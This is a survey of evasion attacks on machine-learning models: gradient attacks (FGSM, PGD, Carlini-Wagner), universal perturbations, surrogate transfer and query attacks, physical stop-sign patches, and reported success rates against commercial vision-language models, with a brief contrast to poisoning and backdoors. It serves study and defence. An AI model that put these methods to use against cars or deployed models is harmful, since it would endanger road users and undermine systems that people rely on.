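# Evasion attacks on deployed machine-learning models: perturbed inputs, physical patches and the problem of detection in cyber-physical systems

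## Trained models in control loops and what an evasion attack is

In an evasion attack, an attacker manipulates the input to a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, so that its output is wrong, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with harmless words until a mail filter lets it through, or someone might stick a pattern on a stop sign so that the software in a passing car fails to detect it. Researchers call the manipulated input an adversarial example if a person would still judge it correctly, as when a reader can tell that the padded mail is an advertisement or a driver can still recognize the stop sign.

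The error has different consequences in the two cases. The car is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software reads sensors and moves physical equipment. Drones, factory robots and water plants are also cyber-physical systems. A wrong output in such a system can cause a wrong movement, but it usually passes through more software first. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that many studies cover tricking single models, but much less is known about how an attacker could use those tricks against a system composed of several models.

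### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second). Its camera records 20 frames a second, so the car travels 67 centimetres between frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a braking distance of around 15 metres at this speed. If the sign comes into view at 45 metres, the car has 30 metres to detect it before it must brake, or a little over two seconds and about 45 frames.

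Each frame is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The frame goes to an object detector, a neural network that lists the objects in the picture. Each entry has a box (where the object is), a label (what it is) and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (how strongly the network's computation supports the entry). The software discards entries that score below a set threshold.

Detectors miss objects even when no one is attacking them. Wang and colleagues filmed an unaltered, full-size stop sign at the roadside and ran the video through several detectors. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, detected the sign in every frame within 20 metres but in only 80% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. The older YOLOv2 detected it in 31% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and in none beyond that.

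For this reason, the detector's output goes to a tracker. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that tracking builds the trajectories of surrounding objects from successive detections, and that engineers design it to tolerate detection errors. The tracker in Wang and colleagues' set-up uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where an object will appear in the next frame, then corrects the prediction using the detector's output. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, the tracker maintains the track from the prediction alone. Over the last ten metres before the braking point, our car records about 15 frames. At YOLOv3's rates, the sign is detected in about 13 of them, which is more than enough for the tracker.

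The planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and a speed. If the objects include a stop sign, the planned speed falls to zero at the stop line. The controller compares the planned speed with the actual speed and sets the brakes to match. To stop within 15 metres, the car has to slow by about 6 metres per second every second. As it slows, the next frame shows the sign from a new distance, and the computation runs again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what its sensors read next.

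*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the same order of stages for cars that also carry laser scanners (lidar), radar and ultrasonic sensors, ending in commands to throttle, steering and brakes. Smaller machines skip stages. The model cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) crop each camera frame to its lower half, shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels and pass it to a network that outputs the coordinates of a single point on the road. A simple controller turns the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle, and the motors receive a new command every 50 milliseconds. These cars have no tracker or planner, so an error in that coordinate affects the steering almost directly.

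The later stages' response to an error also depends on how the designers tuned them. Choi and colleagues give a theoretical example in which an attacker tries to stop a self-driving car by making its vision model detect an obstacle that is not there. A car tuned to be cautious slows to a stop, but one tuned to keep traffic flowing changes lane and drives round the false obstacle, so the attacker would have to fake a blockage across several lanes to stop it.

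### What the attacker exploits in the model

The simplest kind of model is a classifier, which assigns an input one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A detector does this for every candidate box in the picture. Developers train both using a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number one could adjust, how fast the loss rises or falls when that number changes a little.

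Training adjusts a model's parameters, often many millions of them, in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make the output worse, and gradient-based evasion algorithms build on it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and ordinary hacking

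In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong before it is deployed. A backdoor is a weakness planted this way that stays dormant until a trigger appears. For example, a model can be trained to read any stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit. A backdoor trigger and an evasion sticker may look alike at the roadside, but the trigger exploits a weakness that somebody planted in the model, while the sticker exploits one that was already there. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker can manipulate, which is training data in poisoning and only the data that the finished model receives in evasion. The US standards agency NIST also separates poisoning from evasion in its current taxonomy.

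Ordinary hacking changes software or messages rather than fooling the network. Nguyen and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on their model cars. In one hacking test, they overwrote the steering values after the network had computed them. In another, they delayed or dropped camera frames. The network made no mistake in the first test and received stale pictures in the second.

They also ran gradient-based pixel attacks, a borderline case of evasion because the perturbation entered the car's software just before the network, on the assumption that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle. An intruder with that much access has an easier option, since overwriting the steering values produced a large, steady steering bias with almost no computation. Pixel attacks inside a car are therefore mainly useful to researchers for measuring how fragile the model is when the attacker has every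 advantage. Car makers have more reason to fear evasion by attackers who never touch the software.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and reach

An attacker may want the model to make any error, or a specific one. For our car, the first attacker succeeds if the model gives a stop sign any other label, while the second might need the label to be "speed limit 80". An attacker can also make a detector miss a real object (a hiding attack) or report one that is not there (an appearing attack), such as a stop sign on an open road with traffic close behind.

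The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its stated goal. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. A sticker that hides a stop sign from the detector in 60% of frames has a success rate of 60% if each frame is an attempt. But if each drive is an attempt, and success means that the car runs past the stop line, the same sticker could have a success rate of zero, because the tracker needs to receive detections from only some of the frames.

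A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli warn against reading "black-box" as total ignorance, since anyone who attacks a sign recogniser knows that it takes in pixels and that its developers trained it on pictures of signs. With that knowledge, an attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate model and attack the surrogate, in the hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the hidden target. The white-box case remains the standard for testing because it approximates the defender's worst case.

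Reach concerns the point at which the attacker can touch the input.

- With digital reach, the attacker sets the numbers that enter the model. For a mail filter, a malware scanner or a website that accepts photographs this is the normal situation, because the attacker supplies the file.
- With reach into the scene, the attacker changes what the camera looks at. Nguyen and colleagues did this with a projector that threw false lane lines onto the track.
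- With reach to the sensor, the attacker acts on the measuring device, for instance by shining a laser into it.

Gupta and Passerone rate the skill and equipment needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch in its line of sight may be enough. They rate lidar as medium, because attacking it requires a calibrated laser, and radar as medium to high, because that requires programmable radio equipment.

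### How large a change the attacker may make

An attacker with no limits could replace the picture of the stop sign with a picture of a tree, and the model would be right to report a tree. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow, measured by a norm. Three norms are common. Suppose an attacker changes an input of three numbers from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The change is (0.03, 0, −0.04).

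| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many numbers changed | 2 |
| L2 | straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) | 0.05 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.04 |

The choice of norm matters more as inputs grow. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 lets the attacker shift every number by 0.03, which produces an L2 distance of 11.6, although most people would not notice the change in any single pixel.

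A budget of this kind works well for digital images. The attacker can set each pixel separately, and if no pixel changes visibly, the correct answer cannot have changed, so researchers can test thousands of images without having a person check each one. The budget also lets researchers compare attacks and defences on a common scale.

An attacker who uses a sticker is limited instead by its area, its position, the colours a printer can produce and the attention it draws. The attacker can change the surface of the sign but not the pixels of road and sky around it. A 3% shift in brightness may be lost to the printer's inks, the sun's glare or the camera's noise, and whatever survives has to work from many distances, since the sign fills more of the picture in every frame. The sticker can be conspicuous, however, provided that passers-by take it for graffiti or do not care. Wang and colleagues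 therefore let the attacker choose any pixel values inside a restricted region of the sign and change nothing outside it, a set-up that researchers call an adversarial patch.

### From spam filters to neural networks, 2004 to 2013

Biggio and Roli trace the study of these attacks to spam filtering in 2004. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many papers give, when work on image-recognising networks drew wide attention. By 2004, spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their mail, and *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the practice mathematically. The filter it studied, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and marks the message as spam if the sum passes a threshold. In the model, each change to the message has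 a cost to the spammer. The best attack is the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the sum below the threshold, and the spammer makes them only if they cost less than the delivered message is worth. The cost limits changes to a message much as the perturbation budget limits changes to an image, since a message edited until it no longer sells anything is useless to its sender.

In the same year Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried word-padding on two real filters. They made 1,000 versions of a short advertisement for a spyware remover, each with 100 random common English words added. SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate and marked the other 57 as unsure. When the words were drawn from a whole dictionary, it passed none and marked 978 as unsure. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version in both tests, so the attack's success depended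 on the target.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies attackers who must first learn enough about a spam filter to get past it. Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic to assume, as Dalvi and colleagues had, that the spammer knows everything about the filter.

These early attacks worked on simple models, most of them linear, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended evasion to any model with a usable gradient. Its main target was a malicious-PDF detector that counted keywords in each file's structure. Deleting content from a PDF can easily break it, so the attack could only add keywords, up to a fixed number. Adding five to ten got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector and trained a surrogate on only 100 files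 did almost as well. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their output was so flat in places that the gradient gave no direction. Adding a term that made the file more like legitimate ones overcame this. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this line of work with first proving that non-linear malware detectors can also be evaded.

In late 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the problem also affected the deep networks that had recently come to dominate image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label for each picture and searched for the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that made the network output that label. They succeeded on every picture they tried. The network labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after an average change per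 pixel of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, a network was still correct about half the time under noise that made the digits barely readable, but its accuracy fell to zero under computed changes roughly one sixteenth as strong. Some of the examples also transferred, meaning that those made for one network caused errors on another. Between two networks of the same type but different sizes, this happened in 7% of cases in one direction and 20% in the other, while stronger random noise caused no errors.

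## How an attacker computes a small change that fools a model

An attacker who knows a model's parameters can treat evasion as an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, y its correct label, δ the change and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss as far as possible within the perturbation budget ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the L-infinity norm, the size of the largest change to any single number in x. For an image, every number in x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not a valid picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack in this form and pointed out that several earlier methods solved it approximately. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t minimises L(x + δ, t) instead.

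A deep network's loss is too complicated a function of its inputs to maximize exactly in practice. For a linear model, one line of arithmetic gives the exact maximum and shows how changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

### A linear model with 3,072 inputs

Suppose a model takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and reports a stop sign if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One image of a stop sign scores 0.5, so the attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.5 to change the label. The attacker can change each number by at most 8/255 (about 0.031, or eight brightness levels).

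The best change lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each of these changes lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.46, and the model no longer reports a stop sign.

If the attacker moves each input by the same 8/255 but chooses each direction by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The score stays close to 0.5, and the chance that such a change flips the label is below one in 10¹⁷⁹.

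Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though the limit on the change to each input, ε, stays the same. When the weights are equal in size, the aligned change is √n times as strong as a typical random one, which is 55 times here and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

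A linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. The calculation raised it to 99% with a budget of 0.25. A person can still read the altered digits despite the seemingly large budget, because the original images are almost purely black and white.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Close to any given image, though, it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient g of the loss:

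L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The sum is largest when every δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses its full allowance. This gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The size of each gradient entry does not matter because the L-infinity norm limits each pixel's change separately, and an attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel less than the limit allows. The computation needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The method that Szegedy and colleagues had used a year earlier ran a slow search for every image, so the main improvement was speed. Researchers could now attack whole test sets and generate adversarial examples during training.

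In the 2014 experiments, a neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits changed in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This showed at the time that creating an adversarial example did not require an elaborate search. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the network was small and its developers had done nothing to make it resist attack.

The method's weakness is that its linear approximation holds only near the starting image, so a single large step can end at a point where the gradient has a different direction. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which a step sixteen times as long barely helped the attacker: the error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

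### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each one. Kurakin and colleagues had introduced a version of this before Mądry and colleagues studied it as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π is projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity norm, this only means clipping each number. For example, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 3, a pixel with brightness 120 reaches 126 after two upward steps. A third would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 125. The fast gradient sign method cannot make this correction because it sets each pixel's direction once, at the start.

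In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. One full step produced a wrong label on 49.2% of the images, while ten small steps did so on 99.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the model's loss step by step, so it can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget around each of five images. The runs ended at many different maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient attacks. Their evidence was experimental, not a proof, and they acknowledged that a few isolated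 higher maxima could exist. The result still gave researchers a reason to test defences with PGD from several random starts.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the greatest damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that makes the model output a chosen label t:

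minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small, the second penalises any output other than t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a similar formulation, with the ordinary training loss as the second term. Carlini and Wagner tried seven choices for that term and found that the training loss was the worst. The best choice gave changes about a third as large as the training loss did.

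A classifier computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. When the model is very confident, small changes to the image have almost no effect on the probability of any other label. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient for the training loss of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. If c, the weight on this loss, is large enough to start the search, it is therefore far too large once the gradient grows, and the search moves to the target label without keeping the change small.

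They avoided this by working with the logits Z directly:

f(x′) = max( largest logit other than Zₜ − Zₜ, −κ )

The first expression is positive while some other label scores higher than t, and it falls to zero when t's score matches the highest of the others. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling there. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until t's score is higher by κ, which gives an example that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

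Carlini and Wagner made two further changes that made the search more dependable. Clipping pixels to the valid range can disturb an optimiser, so they wrote each pixel of the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. This expression lies between 0 and 1 for any w. They also searched for the smallest c that still produced the target label. In their comparison of the seven choices, this took 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs one. They noted that a tenth of those steps was nearly always enough.

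The extra work made the new attacks effective against a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Its developers had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. The older attacks had failed on distilled networks because they were too weak. In an extreme case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, one brightness level out of 256, produced a wrong label on an undefended ImageNet classifier.

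### One change for many inputs

All three methods compute a new change for each image. A camera in a moving car takes a new image every 50 milliseconds, and the attacker does not know what each one will contain.

The linear model has no such difficulty, because its best change depends on the weights alone. The same pattern lowers the score of every image by 0.96. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so it was not obvious that one pattern could serve for many. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that it can. The procedure starts with an empty pattern v and goes through a collection of images one at a time:

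1. Add v to the next image. If the model already gives a wrong label, go on to the following image.
2. Otherwise compute the smallest extra change Δv that pushes this image across the boundary to another label.
3. Replace v by Π(v + Δv), where the projection keeps the pattern within the budget.

The procedure passes repeatedly through the collection of images until the pattern v causes errors on the desired share of them. These patterns also changed the labels the model assigned to most images outside the collection, and transferred to other networks. Printed adversarial patches rely on the same idea, since one fixed pattern has to work in every frame.

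### Attacking through a surrogate

The methods described so far need the model's gradient, and therefore its parameters. An attacker who lacks the parameters can run the same computations on a surrogate model and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found some transfer between small networks in their 2013 experiments, and Wang, Ge and colleagues have now measured it for more than a hundred methods under uniform conditions. The table gives some of their results for attacks that aim at any wrong label. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which have a different design.

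| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps, computed on ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum, computed on ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Ten steps with momentum, computed on four convolutional networks including ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 65.3% |

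The rates count every wrong label, including any the model would have given the unaltered image, so the attack may have caused few of the errors in the lowest rates.

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on all three other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because with more steps the change exploits details that only ResNet-50 has. Momentum, added in the third row, carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next step, which smooths out some of these details. Other methods compute the gradient on shifted, resized or otherwise altered copies of the image. The most successful of these reached a 90.6% success rate on ViT with changes computed using only ResNet-50.

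Attacking an ensemble of several surrogates at once works for a similar reason. Each surrogate's gradient has a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own. When the attacker averages the gradients of K surrogates, the shared part keeps its full size. If the individual parts are unrelated, they partly cancel, as random changes did in the linear example, and their variance falls to 1/K of its original value. A change computed from this average is therefore more likely to fool a model that the attacker has never seen. The reason separately trained models share directions is related to the reason they are vulnerable to small changes.

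*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) gives rounded success rates for attacks on GPT-4o, an older commercial model that reads images and text. Attacks computed on a single open model, called a surrogate, succeeded in 13% or 16% of attempts, depending on the surrogate. Attacks computed on both surrogates together succeeded in 41%, but adding a third and a fourth raised this only to 43% and 45%. A new surrogate helps less when it resembles those already in use.

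Transferring a specific wrong label to another model is much harder than transferring just any error. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, one method made ResNet-50 output the chosen label on all 1,000 images, but ViT output that label on only 0.9% of them. The best method in the same group reached 41.5% on ViT after 300 steps, compared with 63.2% after ten steps when any wrong label counted.

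### Transfer to current commercial models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested transfer on commercial models that describe images in words. Their attack alters one picture until the surrogates represent it internally in much the same way as a second picture, which shows what the attacker wants the model to report. The surrogates were four openly available versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The budget was 16/255, and the attack did not query the commercial models while computing the images.

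GPT-6 Astra gave a description matching the second picture for 60% of the pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol for 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 97%. When Zhao and colleagues added two surrogate models of other designs, the rates rose to 73%, 75% and 99%.

Part of the improvement over earlier attacks came from noticing how unstable the surrogates' gradients were. Transformers cut a picture into a fixed grid of tiles, so a shift of a few pixels changes what every tile contains. Two crops of the same picture gave almost entirely different gradients, even when the crops largely overlapped. Averaging the gradients over ten crops at each step gave a steadier direction for changing the picture.

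With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. These rates also depend on the judgment of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under attack, which decided whether each description matched. On a stricter test, which required every keyword that people had assigned to the second picture, the original four-surrogate attack succeeded in 20%, 16% and 48% of attempts. At a budget of 4/255, the attack remained weak against both GPT-6 models.

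As of 2026, attacks can transfer to closed models, but the success rate depends heavily on how closely the output must match the attacker's goal. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs for each of five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reports an average success rate of 66.7%. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that, at a demanding similarity threshold of 0.8, its new attack succeeded in 17.7% of attempts on GPT-5.4 and an earlier attack in 2.1%.

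### Attacking with queries

An attacker who can query the target and see its outputs does not need a surrogate model. The number of queries required depends on whether the system returns scores or only a label.

Suppose the attacker in the linear example sees the score but not the weights. Raising one input by 8/255 moves the score up or down by 0.000314, which reveals the sign of that input's weight. After one query for the original image and one for each of 1,594 inputs, the attacker knows enough signs to lower the score by 0.5. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from these queries, because the label is "stop sign" every time.

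Testing inputs one by one is too slow for larger images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 300,000 queries for a single gradient if the attacker tried each number both up and down. Attackers therefore estimate the gradient from random directions u₁ to uₙ, each of which changes all the pixels at once:

g ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σⱼ [ L(x + σuⱼ, y) − L(x − σuⱼ, y) ] · uⱼ

Here σ is a small step. Each pair of queries measures how steeply the loss rises along one direction, and the sum weights each direction by that slope. The attacker then uses the estimate in place of the true gradient in PGD.

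Random search does not estimate the gradient. The Square Attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it helps. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual measure of progress, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds once this margin turns negative, and fails if the allowed number of queries runs out first.

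An attacker who sees only the model's labels must start from an image that the model already gets wrong. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point on the decision boundary, where the label changes. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The Boundary Attack then takes random steps along the boundary to look for points closer to the original. HopSkipJump queries the model with small random variations of a boundary point and uses the side on which each one falls to estimate the boundary's orientation.

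A third method, RayS, searches only among changes that move every pixel by the same amount, up or down. It reverses the direction of blocks of pixels, then of smaller and smaller blocks, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary nearer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this search approaches the direction of the fast gradient sign method, provided the errors in choosing blocks stay small. An attacker who sees only labels can thus find roughly the direction that a white-box attacker computes in one step, but needs many queries to do so.

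*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best attacks that use scores need dozens of queries, while those that use only labels need thousands. Withholding scores therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues note that many commercial systems withhold scores anyway, because of privacy and the limited computing power of phones.

An attacker can also use queries to train a surrogate to copy the target's answers. This takes many queries at the start but none for later images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports that the best earlier method of this kind, limited to 150,000 queries, led to a success rate of 55% on a standard set of small photographs. A new method that uses an image generator reached 71%.

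Query attacks also risk detection, because they send long runs of nearly identical images, which an operator can look for. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) recognised five known attacks after an average of 20 queries on small images and 45 on larger ones. Attackers adapt in turn, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, an earlier detector of this type, caught none of their attacks.

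Some queries are also riskier than others, for instance when a service may react to an image that it recognises as forbidden. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) cites an attack that was designed to avoid such queries and sent about ten million harmless queries for every 1,000 risky ones.

An attacker who is able to query the target model can sometimes succeed more often without doing so. In a test on AI agents that recommend products, *Visual Inception* (2026) found that an ensemble attack with no queries succeeded in 71.3% of attempts, compared with 58.3% for an attack that estimated gradients from 1,000 score queries.

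### What a physical attacker can use

An attacker may want to place a printed pattern beside the road to fool a commercial car whose software is closed. The three gradient attacks do not apply directly unless the attacker buys the same car and manages to extract the model from its computer. Attacks that use scores also fail if the attacker cannot see the scores. At most, the attacker may be able to see on the display whether the car has recognised a sign, or see the car slow down.

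An attacker could in principle still use label-only queries, but each one would require printing a new pattern and driving past it. At five minutes per query, 1,000 queries would take 83 hours, and these attacks often need several thousand. Repeated halving also depends on consistent labels, but light and distance vary between drives, so the same pattern can produce different ones. An attacker who owns the car could work faster by showing patterns on a screen in front of its camera, though a pattern that works on a screen may fail on the road.

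Transfer is the practical choice because the attacker can compute many candidate patterns on an ensemble of open models without touching the car, then use a few real trials to pick the best. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that no amount of computing guarantees success, because the hidden model may differ from every surrogate. An attack that only has to cause some error, such as making a detector miss a stop sign, also transfers more easily than one that has to cause a specific error, such as making it report a particular speed limit. The success rates above for commercial models come from image files given directly to the model, without being printed or photographed.

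## Why trained models respond to such small changes

Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial examples since 2013 but have not agreed on one. A good explanation should account for transfer, even between networks trained on different data. It should also indicate whether better training could remove the weakness or every accurate model must have it.

### Near-linear behaviour

Researchers first attributed this sensitivity to the non-linearity of deep networks, or to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. As in the linear model with 3,072 inputs, thousands of tiny changes add up when they all push the output the same way. This would also explain why attacks transfer between models if networks trained for the same task learn similar weights,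 because a perturbation in one direction would then work against all of them.

Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and apply a single linear formula within each. If the linear account were exact, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks work far better with many small steps than with one, although the extra steps would not help against a linear network.

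Neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, so neither objection rules out approximate linearity. The linearity account still explains how small changes add up, but not why networks give so much weight to patterns that people ignore.

### Geometry in many dimensions

Another group of theories attributes adversarial examples to ordinary errors. Suppose the inputs of one class follow a normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical input lies about 55 units from the centre. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 units of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this distance to only 4.75.

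In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a similar bound for a simple artificial dataset. The bound depends on the model's error rate, not its type, and the networks they trained came close to it. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes limits that apply even to classifiers with no ordinary errors, if the classes lie too close together.

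Photographs, however, do not follow a normal distribution. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes instead that they lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A network can learn to classify points on the surface correctly and still be wrong just off it, and many directions lead off it. This cannot be the whole explanation either, since Salvatore and colleagues cite work that found adversarial examples on the surface too.

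*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) tested the geometric theories on images of different sizes. As the theories predict, attacks became easier on larger images, but real images violated key assumptions of the proofs. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly, which is also evidence against inevitability. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concludes that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that nobody can calculate it for real images.

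Geometry also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. The theorems show that every model has errors nearby, but two models could have them in different places. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that networks with random weights are already vulnerable to small changes, so the weakness can appear without training.

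### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks exploit patterns that really do help to classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

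E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns to use both kinds.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on images that looked mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

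1. They assigned each training image a target label, usually a wrong one.
2. They computed a small change that made a standard network output that label.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on the changed images with their new labels.
4. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

A person looking at the training set would see, for example, dogs labelled "cat". If the changes exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing useful about real cats. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered photographs and results for a reduced version of ImageNet.

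| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, target labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, same wrong label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

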